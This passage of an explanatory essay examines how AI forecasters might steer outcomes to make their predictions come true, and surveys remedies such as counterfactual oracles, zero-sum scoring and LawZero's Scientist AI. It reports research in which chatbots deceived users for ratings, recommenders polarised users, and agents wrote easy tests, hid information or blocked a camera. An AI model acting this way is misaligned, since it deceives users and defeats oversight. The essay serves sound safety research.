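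The drift itself proves little, because the experimenters built it into the simulation and users' interests also changed under ordinary training. Comparing the two training methods is more informative, because they used the same measure of accuracy but affected the audience differently.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, reports a pattern that looks more deliberate. They trained a recommender of political content to maximise long-term engagement among simulated users. It learned to polarise users with its early recommendations so that later recommendations would reliably please them. The developer had explicitly asked for long-term engagement, so the incentive to steer users was easy to see.

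Language models can learn similar behaviour from user ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. Some chatbots learned to manipulate or deceive users for better ratings, for example by claiming that a failed booking had succeeded. Even when only 2 per cent of users were easy to manipulate, chatbots learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Extra safety training, or a second model acting as a judge, sometimes helped and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

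The false booking is like the heated sensor because the chatbot's rating improves while the traveller still has no room. Average behaviour also seems to be a poor test, since a developer who checked a few dozen typical conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong.

In a milder case involving real users, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The model got those ratings by changing its answers. Steering here would mean changing the users to make them easier to please, and nobody showed that the model had done that.

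### How developers train AI forecasters

Developers mostly train AI forecasters on events whose results they already know. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 yes-or-no questions built from news articles. For each question, they showed the model only the news available on a past date, asked for a probability and scored it against what had happened. This training improved the model's Brier score on questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus from 0.247 to 0.179 and roughly halved its calibration error.

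This training used reinforcement learning but did not reward steering, because a forecast can't change an event that is already over. The forecaster also couldn't influence the record of what happened, because a separate language model decided whether each event had occurred and never saw the forecasts. Turtel and colleagues did not evaluate what happens when people use the forecasts.

*OpenForecaster* (Nikhil Chandak and colleagues, 2025) also learns from questions based on past news, using articles its developers have already retrieved. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let their model search a dated news archive itself and had it answer the same question on several dates before the result. They trained it on 3,965 combinations of event and date, drawn from 1,028 Polymarket events. Its Brier score on later events fell from 0.731 to 0.626. (For questions with several possible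 answers, this version of the score runs from 0, the best, to 2.) When they applied the OpenForecaster method to the same starting model, the score worsened to 0.765, probably because that model had learned to read evidence but not to look for it, and made about a third fewer searches than the untrained one.

Practising on several dates helped early forecasts most. The gain was 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before the result and 0.017 for those made within three days of it. Ye and colleagues also chose among saved versions of their model using events that had already ended, so this selection could not reward steering either.

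Live training is different because the questions are still open when the model answers them. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects about 2,000 candidate questions a day from 72 websites and keeps around 500. At 8 pm, the model searches the web and gives a probability for each. At 8.30 the next evening, the system looks up the results, assigns the rewards and updates the model. Three open-source models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds.

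These forecasts could in principle affect their outcomes, but they have about a day to do so, and the training loop stores them without publishing them. One sample question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a two-degree range, which is similar to the question that someone may have rigged in Paris. But the model can only search the web and report a number.

| System or contest | Purpose | Time from forecast to result | Result already settled? |
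|---|---|---|---|
| Future-as-Label | Training | Days to several weeks | Yes |
| AlphaBet | Training | Days to weeks | Yes |
| FutureWorld | Training | About one day | No |
| FutureEval, spring 2026 | Contest | Under five months | No |

The usual way of calculating rewards may also weaken the incentive to steer. Turtel and colleagues have the model answer each question four times, score all four answers against the same result, and reinforce those that beat the group's average. Suppose a developer trained a model this way on open questions and published its forecasts. If the forecasts made an event more likely, the four answers would share most of the benefit, and subtracting the average would largely cancel it. Subtracting the average therefore has an effect similar to context swapping, although nobody seems to have introduced it for that purpose. The effect would disappear if the developer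 compared answers to different questions, each with its own audience.

Selection by people is harder to rule out. Teams enter forecasting systems in live contests and keep the changes that seem to improve their scores. This is an outer loop like the one in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, with developers doing the ranking. It could favour steering if the contestants' forecasts influenced outcomes enough, though for most contest questions they probably have almost no influence.

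Exaggerated forecasts would not be enough to show that a model was steering. Ye and colleagues found that dividing each group's rewards by their spread, a routine step in reinforcement learning, can cause exaggeration by itself. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.8 and the model's answers vary slightly around 0.8. Small differences between answers change the Brier score only a quarter as much if the event happens as they do if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread removes that difference in scale, which gives too much weight to the more likely outcome. The model then learns as if the true probability were about 0.94. In Ye and colleagues' tests, this step made forecasts too extreme but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. All of the events had already ended, so steering could not have caused any of the exaggeration.

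### Skill and readership

By mid-2026, the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best people on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

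However, the human baseline was old. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. It planned to collect new predictions in the autumn of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raised further objections. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its points are easy to check. Some of the "market questions" were about matters such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, for which a system can use a sports database. An AI system that can see a market's price may also copy it. An earlier analysis by the institute had found a correlation of 0.994 between one model's forecasts and market prices.

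Another contest avoids the problem of the old baseline. In the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions over the same period. The professionals won by 1.25 points per question, which was not statistically significant. A year earlier they had won by about 20. The round had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, and Metaculus expected all the questions to resolve between January and May. The claim of rough parity therefore seems sound for questions of this kind, but the contest provides very little evidence about questions that take years to resolve.

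Greater skill does not by itself give a forecaster more influence. The most accurate bot in a contest has almost none if only the organisers read its answers, while a mediocre model that supplies the default forecast in a bank's software may have a great deal. In the earlier example where 0.6 is the only correct forecast, the most that a forecaster can gain by steering, as long as its best report stays below 1, is

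0.01*w*² / (1 − 2*w*),

where *w* is its influence. The forecaster's skill at judging the original odds does not appear in the formula. If twice as many people act on the forecast and *w* rises from 0.05 to 0.10, the possible gain goes up about four and a half times. It is still only about 0.0001, so a forecaster needs a large audience before steering is worth much.

Skill does matter indirectly. People are more likely to believe a forecaster with a good record, which is why Morgenstern thought authority undermines prediction. A more capable system may also be better at predicting how its readers will respond. If millions of people consult the same model, its errors reach all of them at once, whereas the errors of many independent forecasters would partly cancel out. Errors cancel less when forecasters copy one another, as the pollsters did in the earlier example.

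A system's influence also depends on what it can do besides forecast. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that broad access to tools can turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary order or alert. A system that forecasts a company's share price and also trades the shares can move the price more directly than by persuading readers.

### Attention to the grader

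A forecaster that had learned to seek high scores in general could steer after release even if its training never rewarded steering. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning can push models toward seeking high scores. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. The later versions sided with the grader more often.

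That experiment is not evidence that models steer outcomes, because a model could satisfy the grader just by giving a different answer. To steer an outcome, a forecaster would also have to recognise that its forecast affects the event, predict the direction of the effect and give a less honest number to get a better score later. The experiment tested none of those steps. A model that optimises only for its grade might well forecast honestly, since on most questions that is the surest way to get a good grade.

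The finding weakens the reassurance that replayed questions give a model no reason to steer later. That holds if the model learns only to match past results, but if it learns to aim for whatever the grader will reward, it might start steering once people read its forecasts. Nobody knows which of these better describes current forecasting models.

### The missing test at long horizons

The clear demonstrations of learned systems changing their own data to score better come from simulations. The experiments closest to forecasting are Krueger and colleagues' two-number task and some later ones in which Rubi Hudson tested a remedy. In an August 2026 review of forecasting agents, Xu and colleagues accept that published forecasts can influence markets but conclude that evaluations have not yet established such effects. Some of those evaluations replay historical prices, which can't respond to a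 forecast, and results from live evaluations were not yet available.

No comparable experiment exists for horizons of a year or more. Testing for steering at those horizons would require two forecasters with similar records, one rewarded on the results of its own published forecasts and the other trained only on events that had already ended. For each new question, the experimenter would choose at random which forecaster's forecast to publish, then compare how often the events happened in the two groups of questions.

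Such a test might not need many questions. In the earlier example, a forecaster with a year to influence events reports 1.00 instead of 0.60 and raises the events' probability from 60 to 78 per cent. With 50 questions in each group, that difference would be about two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. Comparing Brier scores instead would take more than a thousand questions per group, because the average score improves by only about 0.02. The influence in this example is invented and very large, and a real effect would probably be smaller and need more questions. The experimenter would also need an audience that acts on the forecasts, and would have to wait a year for the first results. If the events mattered to anyone, publishing a forecast that might push them in the wrong direction would be hard to justify.

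## Ways to remove the reward for steering

Developers can change how they reward forecasters without waiting for that experiment, because several proposals would remove the reward for steering whether or not today's systems respond to it. Some also change what the forecast is about, and nearly all require more resources or become less reliable as the horizon gets longer.

### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

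A forecast can't change an outcome through its readers if it has none. Armstrong and O'Rourke use this fact in a design they call the counterfactual oracle. The oracle answers each question, and a random draw then decides whether people will see the answer. Usually they will, in which case the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads it. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic scorer then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

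I × S,

where S is a proper score and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is its honest prediction of what will happen in that case. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, however good it might be at that. This holds even if the oracle deliberately maximises its reward, provided that it can't manipulate the automatic scorer.

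The drawback is that the published forecast predicts what would happen if it were not published. For the bridge, this oracle would announce 50,000 cars, and 35,000 would come. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

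Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who asks the question intends to read the answer. That is a good objection if the reader wants to know what will happen. But a health minister may want to know what would happen if nobody responded, as in the Ebola projection, and then the world where nobody reads the answer is the right one to describe. The two worlds differ more as a forecast gains influence, so over a long horizon this kind of answer is best read as a baseline.

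The answer to a ten-year question also has to stay unread for ten years. Suppose a developer hides 5 per cent of answers and wants 500 scored ten-year forecasts. It has to ask 10,000 questions, go without answers to 500 of them, and wait a decade for the first reward. Nobody can put those 500 questions to another oracle in the meantime. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first oracle might foresee people doing so and predict a world in which they read the second oracle's answer. If people asked again every year, with a new 5 per cent draw each time, the chance that all ten answers would go unread would be about one in ten trillion. A single draw therefore has to cover the whole decade, and people have to leave the question alone even when much better systems become available. Some questions also require people to do work while the answer is hidden. For example, an oracle can learn to forecast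 whether a treatment works only if doctors still test the treatment.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids the wait by having the answer erased only in the system's model of the world. People always read the real answer, but the system chooses it by planning in a modelled world where nobody reads it. A ten-year question is therefore as quick to answer as a one-day question. However, people never observe a real decade in which the answer went unread, so they can't check the system's predictions about one.

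Training on past events is an easy way to approximate erasure, since nobody in 2024 could have read a forecast about 2024 that a model makes today. People disagree about whether a capable model trained this way could still favour self-fulfilling answers that it never met in training. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this among four ways steering could arise unintentionally. A model trained only on history may detect, once people use it, that it can now influence the outcome. In an extreme version of the worry, a model asked to continue a text infers that a hostile AI may have filled the future with one particular continuation. The model gives that continuation because it would be so common in such a future, which helps bring that future about. Sceptics find this far-fetched and point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a manipulative answer for making later predictions easier.

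The danger depends on whether a model aims for a high score or only reports what it expects, as with the models that learned to please their grader. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design also protects against a model that aims for reward if developers keep erasing some answers after release, because the answers people read still earn nothing. Training on past events does not protect against such a model. Neither method helps against a model that aims to make its public answers come true regardless of reward.

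### Withholding credit for effects on the world

Developers can also let people read the forecasts but give the forecaster no credit for their effects. The stop-gradient training described earlier does this, and under suitable conditions it leads to a forecast that is correct once published. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, describes this training as a game between two parts of the forecaster. One part chooses a forecast to match current beliefs about the world, and the other revises those beliefs to account for the forecast. The game is in equilibrium only at a fixed point.

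Small steps can prevent the overshooting described earlier, where turnout was 88,000 minus 1.2 times the forecast. If the traffic service starts at 41,000 and each time moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest turnout, its next forecasts will be 39,900, 40,010 and 39,999. Small steps don't help where influence is positive and above one, as at 60 per cent in the bank-run example, because even a tiny correction moves the forecast away from the fixed point.

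The main weakness is that a correct forecast can still be harmful, as in the bank run. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that developers could try to use such a forecaster only where there is only one fixed point and it is desirable.

That condition gets harder to meet as the horizon grows. Suppose the bank has a 30 per cent chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing, and the effect of a standing forecast builds up at 5 per cent a month, as in the earlier calculation. For almost five years only one forecast is correct, and it is never above 30 per cent. In the sixtieth month, two more correct forecasts appear, at about 73 and 76 per cent. A developer who finds the one-year question safe therefore can't assume that the five-year question is safe too.

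The other drawback is delay, since each round of correction needs new outcomes. A forecaster could instead simulate the rounds in seconds with its own model of the world, but it would then need to know how people respond to its forecasts.

### Making two forecasters compete

Much of a forecast's influence comes from its effect on someone's decision. For example, a minister reads a forecast and picks a policy, which changes the outcome. Hudson asks for forecasts that are conditional on the decision, such as what will happen if the minister chooses policy A or policy B. Each forecast takes the minister's choice as given, so it can't change its own outcome through that choice.

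But it can still affect which policy the minister chooses. Hudson gives an example from a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, in which A succeeds half the time and B a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster leads the minister to choose A and expects a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. If the forecaster claims that A succeeds only 20 per cent of the time but is honest about B, the minister chooses B, and the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.19 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The lie also halves the minister's chance of success. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the option that looks best.

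Hudson proposes adding a second forecaster and scoring each on its accuracy minus the other's. A policy whose outcome is easy to predict then raises both forecasters' accuracy equally, so neither gains by promoting it. For each policy, the minister believes the more optimistic of the two forecasts, then picks the policy that looks best.

Suppose both forecasters say 20 per cent for A and 25 per cent for B. The minister chooses B, and both score zero. Either could do better by telling the truth about A. The minister would then choose A, where the honest forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 and its rival 0.34, so the honest forecaster wins by 0.09. Overselling B also fails, because if one forecaster says 60 per cent for B, the minister chooses B, and a rival who honestly says 25 per cent wins by 0.12.

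Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring with two or more forecasters, in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every forecaster is honest about that action. Another theorem shows that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this among rules that treat all outcomes, actions and forecasters alike, so such honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. Forecasters have no positive reason to be honest about actions that nobody takes, but the decision-maker can give them one by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable actions.

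Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. The training deliberately rewarded a neural network for influencing the choice of action. With a single forecaster, accuracy on the chosen action rose the most. Accuracy across all eight actions rose at first but then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising.

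A second experiment began with a forecaster that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum competition between two slightly different predictions from the same network removed the steering faster and more thoroughly than withholding credit for influence did. The results barely changed when Hudson used the Brier score instead of the logarithmic score, or more than two forecasters. This is encouraging evidence that zero-sum competition works in training, though only in a very small environment with one decision-maker.

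The theorem assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities and that each treats the others' forecasts as fixed. Two copies of a capable model might not satisfy the second assumption. If each copy expects the other to match its forecast, both expect a score of zero whether they lie or not, so neither has a reason to correct a shared lie. Hudson's training avoided this by holding the rival's forecast constant during each update.

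Long horizons also make it harder to describe the actions. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit but doesn't specify the dish, so a forecast of a disappointing meal can still influence what the professor orders. More detailed options reduce this influence, and Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search them efficiently by repeatedly halving the list, so that a million options need only 20 comparisons. But a minister who makes one three-way choice a year has 59,049 possible courses over ten years, and at the end the forecasters would be scored on only the one taken. Voters and firms also read the forecast, and conditioning on the minister's choices doesn't remove its influence on theirs.

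### LawZero's Scientist AI

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wants to build a forecaster with no stake in what happens. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives an overview, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the formal argument. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset that separates observed facts from things people have said. For example, "the Earth is flat" is recorded as a claim someone made. This separation is meant to stop the predictor from picking up people's goals by imitating their writing.

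The central requirement is consequence invariance, which means that no part of training may reward, penalise or select a predictor based on the effects of its published forecasts. The predictor may still forecast those effects when asked.

Bengio and colleagues express this mathematically as a symmetry. If two possible futures are equally likely under the predictor's starting assumptions, swapping their labels must make no difference to training. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and if the predictor publishes a probability of a rise that is between 25 and 75 per cent, that becomes the true probability. A forecaster could use this to steer the number towards 10. A consequence-invariant predictor can't, because any upward pull at one position must be matched by an equal downward pull at the same distance on the other side of zero. However, Bengio and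 colleagues acknowledge that the symmetry doesn't rule out a pull towards zero. A number that stays near zero is easier to predict, so the symmetry in this example still allows the kind of steering that accuracy scores reward.

LawZero asks the predictor questions of the form "if you answered *q*, how likely would Y be?" For the bank run, the predictor should reply that publishing 50 per cent would lead to a probability of 47.6 per cent, while publishing 10, 60 or 90 per cent would lead to a probability equal to the published figure. Separate software, which Bengio and colleagues call the scaffold, then looks for an answer that would still be correct once published. If it finds several, it chooses by a rule that people have written down and can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm, so here it would publish 10 per cent. It can also withhold a forecast that would raise the risk of a specified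 harm too far above the risk if nothing were published. The forecast still influences the depositors, but someone has openly chosen the direction, which seems better than letting the first published figure determine it.

The safety argument is about whether training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of this is at most

C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes C as given, and the bound is reassuring only if both numbers are small. The wider argument also depends on a neutral dataset, neutral starting assumptions, and safety checks that would be adequate over a whole deployment if the predictor were honest.

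Nobody can compute C or R directly. To suggest how small R could be, Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. Severe harm follows only if it misjudges 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each given error were made by 1 per cent of predictors, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure is so small almost entirely because the example does assume it, and a single bias, such as underrating slow psychological harm, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. The argument also covers only harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it would not cover a bank run set off by one moderately exaggerated forecast.

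Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating "if you answered *q*" accurately an open problem. We can observe what happens after the answer that the system published, but not what would have happened after the others. Bengio and colleagues propose adding to the data simple cases in which forecasts do change outcomes. They also assume that the causal mechanisms behind future events already appear in the past, which Soros would deny for financial markets. They admit that consequence invariance is hard to test or certify from a predictor's answers alone.

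A traffic service could publish different figures on a hundred Saturdays and learn how drivers respond to each, but a forecaster with a ten-year horizon gets only one observation per question per decade. Asking the predictor about other possible answers takes no more work at ten years than at one week, but hardly anyone could tell whether its replies were right.

### Reporting a range fixed by rule

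Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence outcomes, because people consult a forecaster in order to act on what they learn. Heitzig's concern is that when several forecasts would be correct, a capable system could use any freedom to choose between them to steer towards outcomes it prefers. Heitzig would remove that freedom by having the system report a range, using a rule set in advance.

For the probability of a single event, the rule starts with the probability the event would have if the system declined to answer. It then finds what the probability would become if the system published that figure, and repeats this step with each new figure until the figures settle. The range runs from the first figure to the last.

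Suppose again that the bank has a 30 per cent chance of a run if the newspaper stays silent. Publishing 30 per cent would lower the chance to 24.6 per cent, and publishing 24.6 would lower it to 19.5. Repeating this gives 15.5, then 12.7, and the figures approach 10. The newspaper therefore reports "10 to 30 per cent". If readers settle on any figure within this range, the resulting probability will also be within it. For example, if they take the range to mean 20 per cent, the probability will be 15.8 per cent.

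Heitzig proves that this rule works if the response function is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and if announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing some single figure inside it. Self-defeating forecasts need a more general version. On the bridge, 50,000 cars come if nothing is announced and 35,000 come if 50,000 is announced, so the smallest range that satisfies the general rule is 35,000 to 50,000. If the rule isn't restricted to a continuous range, it can also return scattered values. In Heitzig's example, where uncertainty unsettles the founder of a start-up, it returns everything from 10 to about 26 per cent, plus separate values up to 40.

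For the bank run, the methods in this section that yield an unconditional forecast would give these results:

| Method | Published forecast | Resulting probability of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible Brier score | 100% | 95% |
| Scoring only unread forecasts | 30% | 25% |
| Stop-gradient training, starting at 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Scientist AI, choosing the lowest harm | 10% | 10% |
| Heitzig's range | 10 to 30% | 10 to 25% |

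The reported range depends heavily on the starting figure, which is the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes no forecast. If that chance were 59 per cent, the newspaper would report 10 to 59 per cent, but at 61 per cent it would report 61 to 90 per cent. Heitzig offers an alternative that covers every correct forecast, but here the range would be 10 to 90 per cent, which would give depositors very little information. People still have to choose between the two versions and estimate how the public would react to each possible report. The starting figure may also be hard to define for a well-known forecaster, because its sudden silence about a bank could alarm depositors.

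The range generally widens as a forecast gains influence. If the newspaper's effect builds up at 5 per cent a month, the report is almost exactly 30 per cent for a run next month, 26 to 30 per cent for a run a year away, and 12 to 30 per cent for one five years away. The range widens because the outcome really does depend more on what readers do, but a wider range is less useful to a decision-maker.

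### Rewarding long-range work today

A developer can also avoid rewarding effects on distant outcomes by setting the reward before those outcomes occur. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning can credit an action with rewards that come much later, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's immediate judgement of how useful it will be in the long run. The agent can still carry out a long plan, provided the overseer sees the value of each step.

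The MONA paper tested the method in three settings where an agent could cheat over several steps. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded it for passing its own tests, so it learned to write easy ones. In another, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, and it learned to hide information about the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the third, a simple grid world, an agent learned to block a camera and then collect more reward than its designers intended. MONA prevented these strategies, and agents trained with it earned less measured reward but did better by the designers' standard.

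An agent trained this way also gives up good strategies that its overseer can't recognise in advance. That loss probably grows with the horizon, because people find it harder to judge what will be useful in ten years than tomorrow.

None of the three experiments involved forecasting, but the method would be easy to apply to it. A panel would read a ten-year forecast and its reasoning and mark it the same week, so the forecaster's reward wouldn't depend on how the decade turned out. The forecaster might instead learn to impress the panel, as chatbots trained on users' ratings learned to please users. A developer can check a panel's marks for one-week forecasts against results after a week, but would have to wait a decade to find out whether the panel was rewarding insight or just good writing in ten-year forecasts.

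### Ordinary scenarios

Public institutions already handle feedback more simply, by publishing what they expect under stated conditions. The Ebola projections did this, as do inflation forecasts that assume a given path for interest rates. People who write scenarios rarely earn more when one comes true, so they have little reason to steer outcomes to make their forecasts accurate. Readers also learn how the outcome depends on what they do, which they can't learn from a single forecast, even a correct one.

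Scenarios have no equivalent of Hudson's reward for honesty. A ministry that wants money for hospitals can publish a frightening scenario, and critics will struggle to show that the ministry was wrong because the scenario's conditions will never hold exactly. Readers may also ignore the conditions and treat the worst case as a prediction. Over ten years, a handful of scenarios can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible courses of events, and none may well resemble what happens.

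Even so, scenarios look like the most practical of these options for a ministry that must say something now about the next decade. The ministry doesn't have to stay silent for ten years or have a good estimate of how the public will react to each possible announcement. It could adopt part of Hudson's method by asking two rival teams for probabilities under each policy and later scoring them against each other on the policy it chose, though the teams would still wait ten years for their reward.

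### Choosing models by track record

Even if training never rewards steering, choosing between forecasters by their records can bring back the incentive to steer, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Treutlein and Hudson warn that a search over training methods could do the same if it ranked the methods by accumulated error. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid LawZero's developers to choose between saved versions of a predictor by the errors they made after release. The developers may add observations made after release to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence about the world.

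In the earlier example, the gain from steering at one month is tiny compared with the effect of luck. At five years the gain is so large that a buyer comparing only a few dozen forecasts would strongly prefer the forecaster that steered, but couldn't tell from the scores why it had done so well.

Comparing forecasters on the same events helps only if they have the same information about what people have read. In the five-year example, a rival who knows that the steering forecaster announced 100 per cent can slightly beat it. But a rival who doesn't know this, and honestly says 60 per cent, gets an expected score of 0.16 and looks far worse than the steering forecaster.

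LawZero can control how its own staff choose between predictors, but it can't stop customers from buying whichever forecaster has the best public record. Hudson names economic competition as one of the pressures that could bring steering back. Buyers could protect themselves by judging forecasters on sealed forecasts, which nobody reads until the outcome is known. For ten-year questions, the first sealed records would take ten years to collect, so buyers will probably rely on short-range records instead. Those records give forecasters little reason to steer, but they are weak evidence of how well anyone can forecast ten years ahead.
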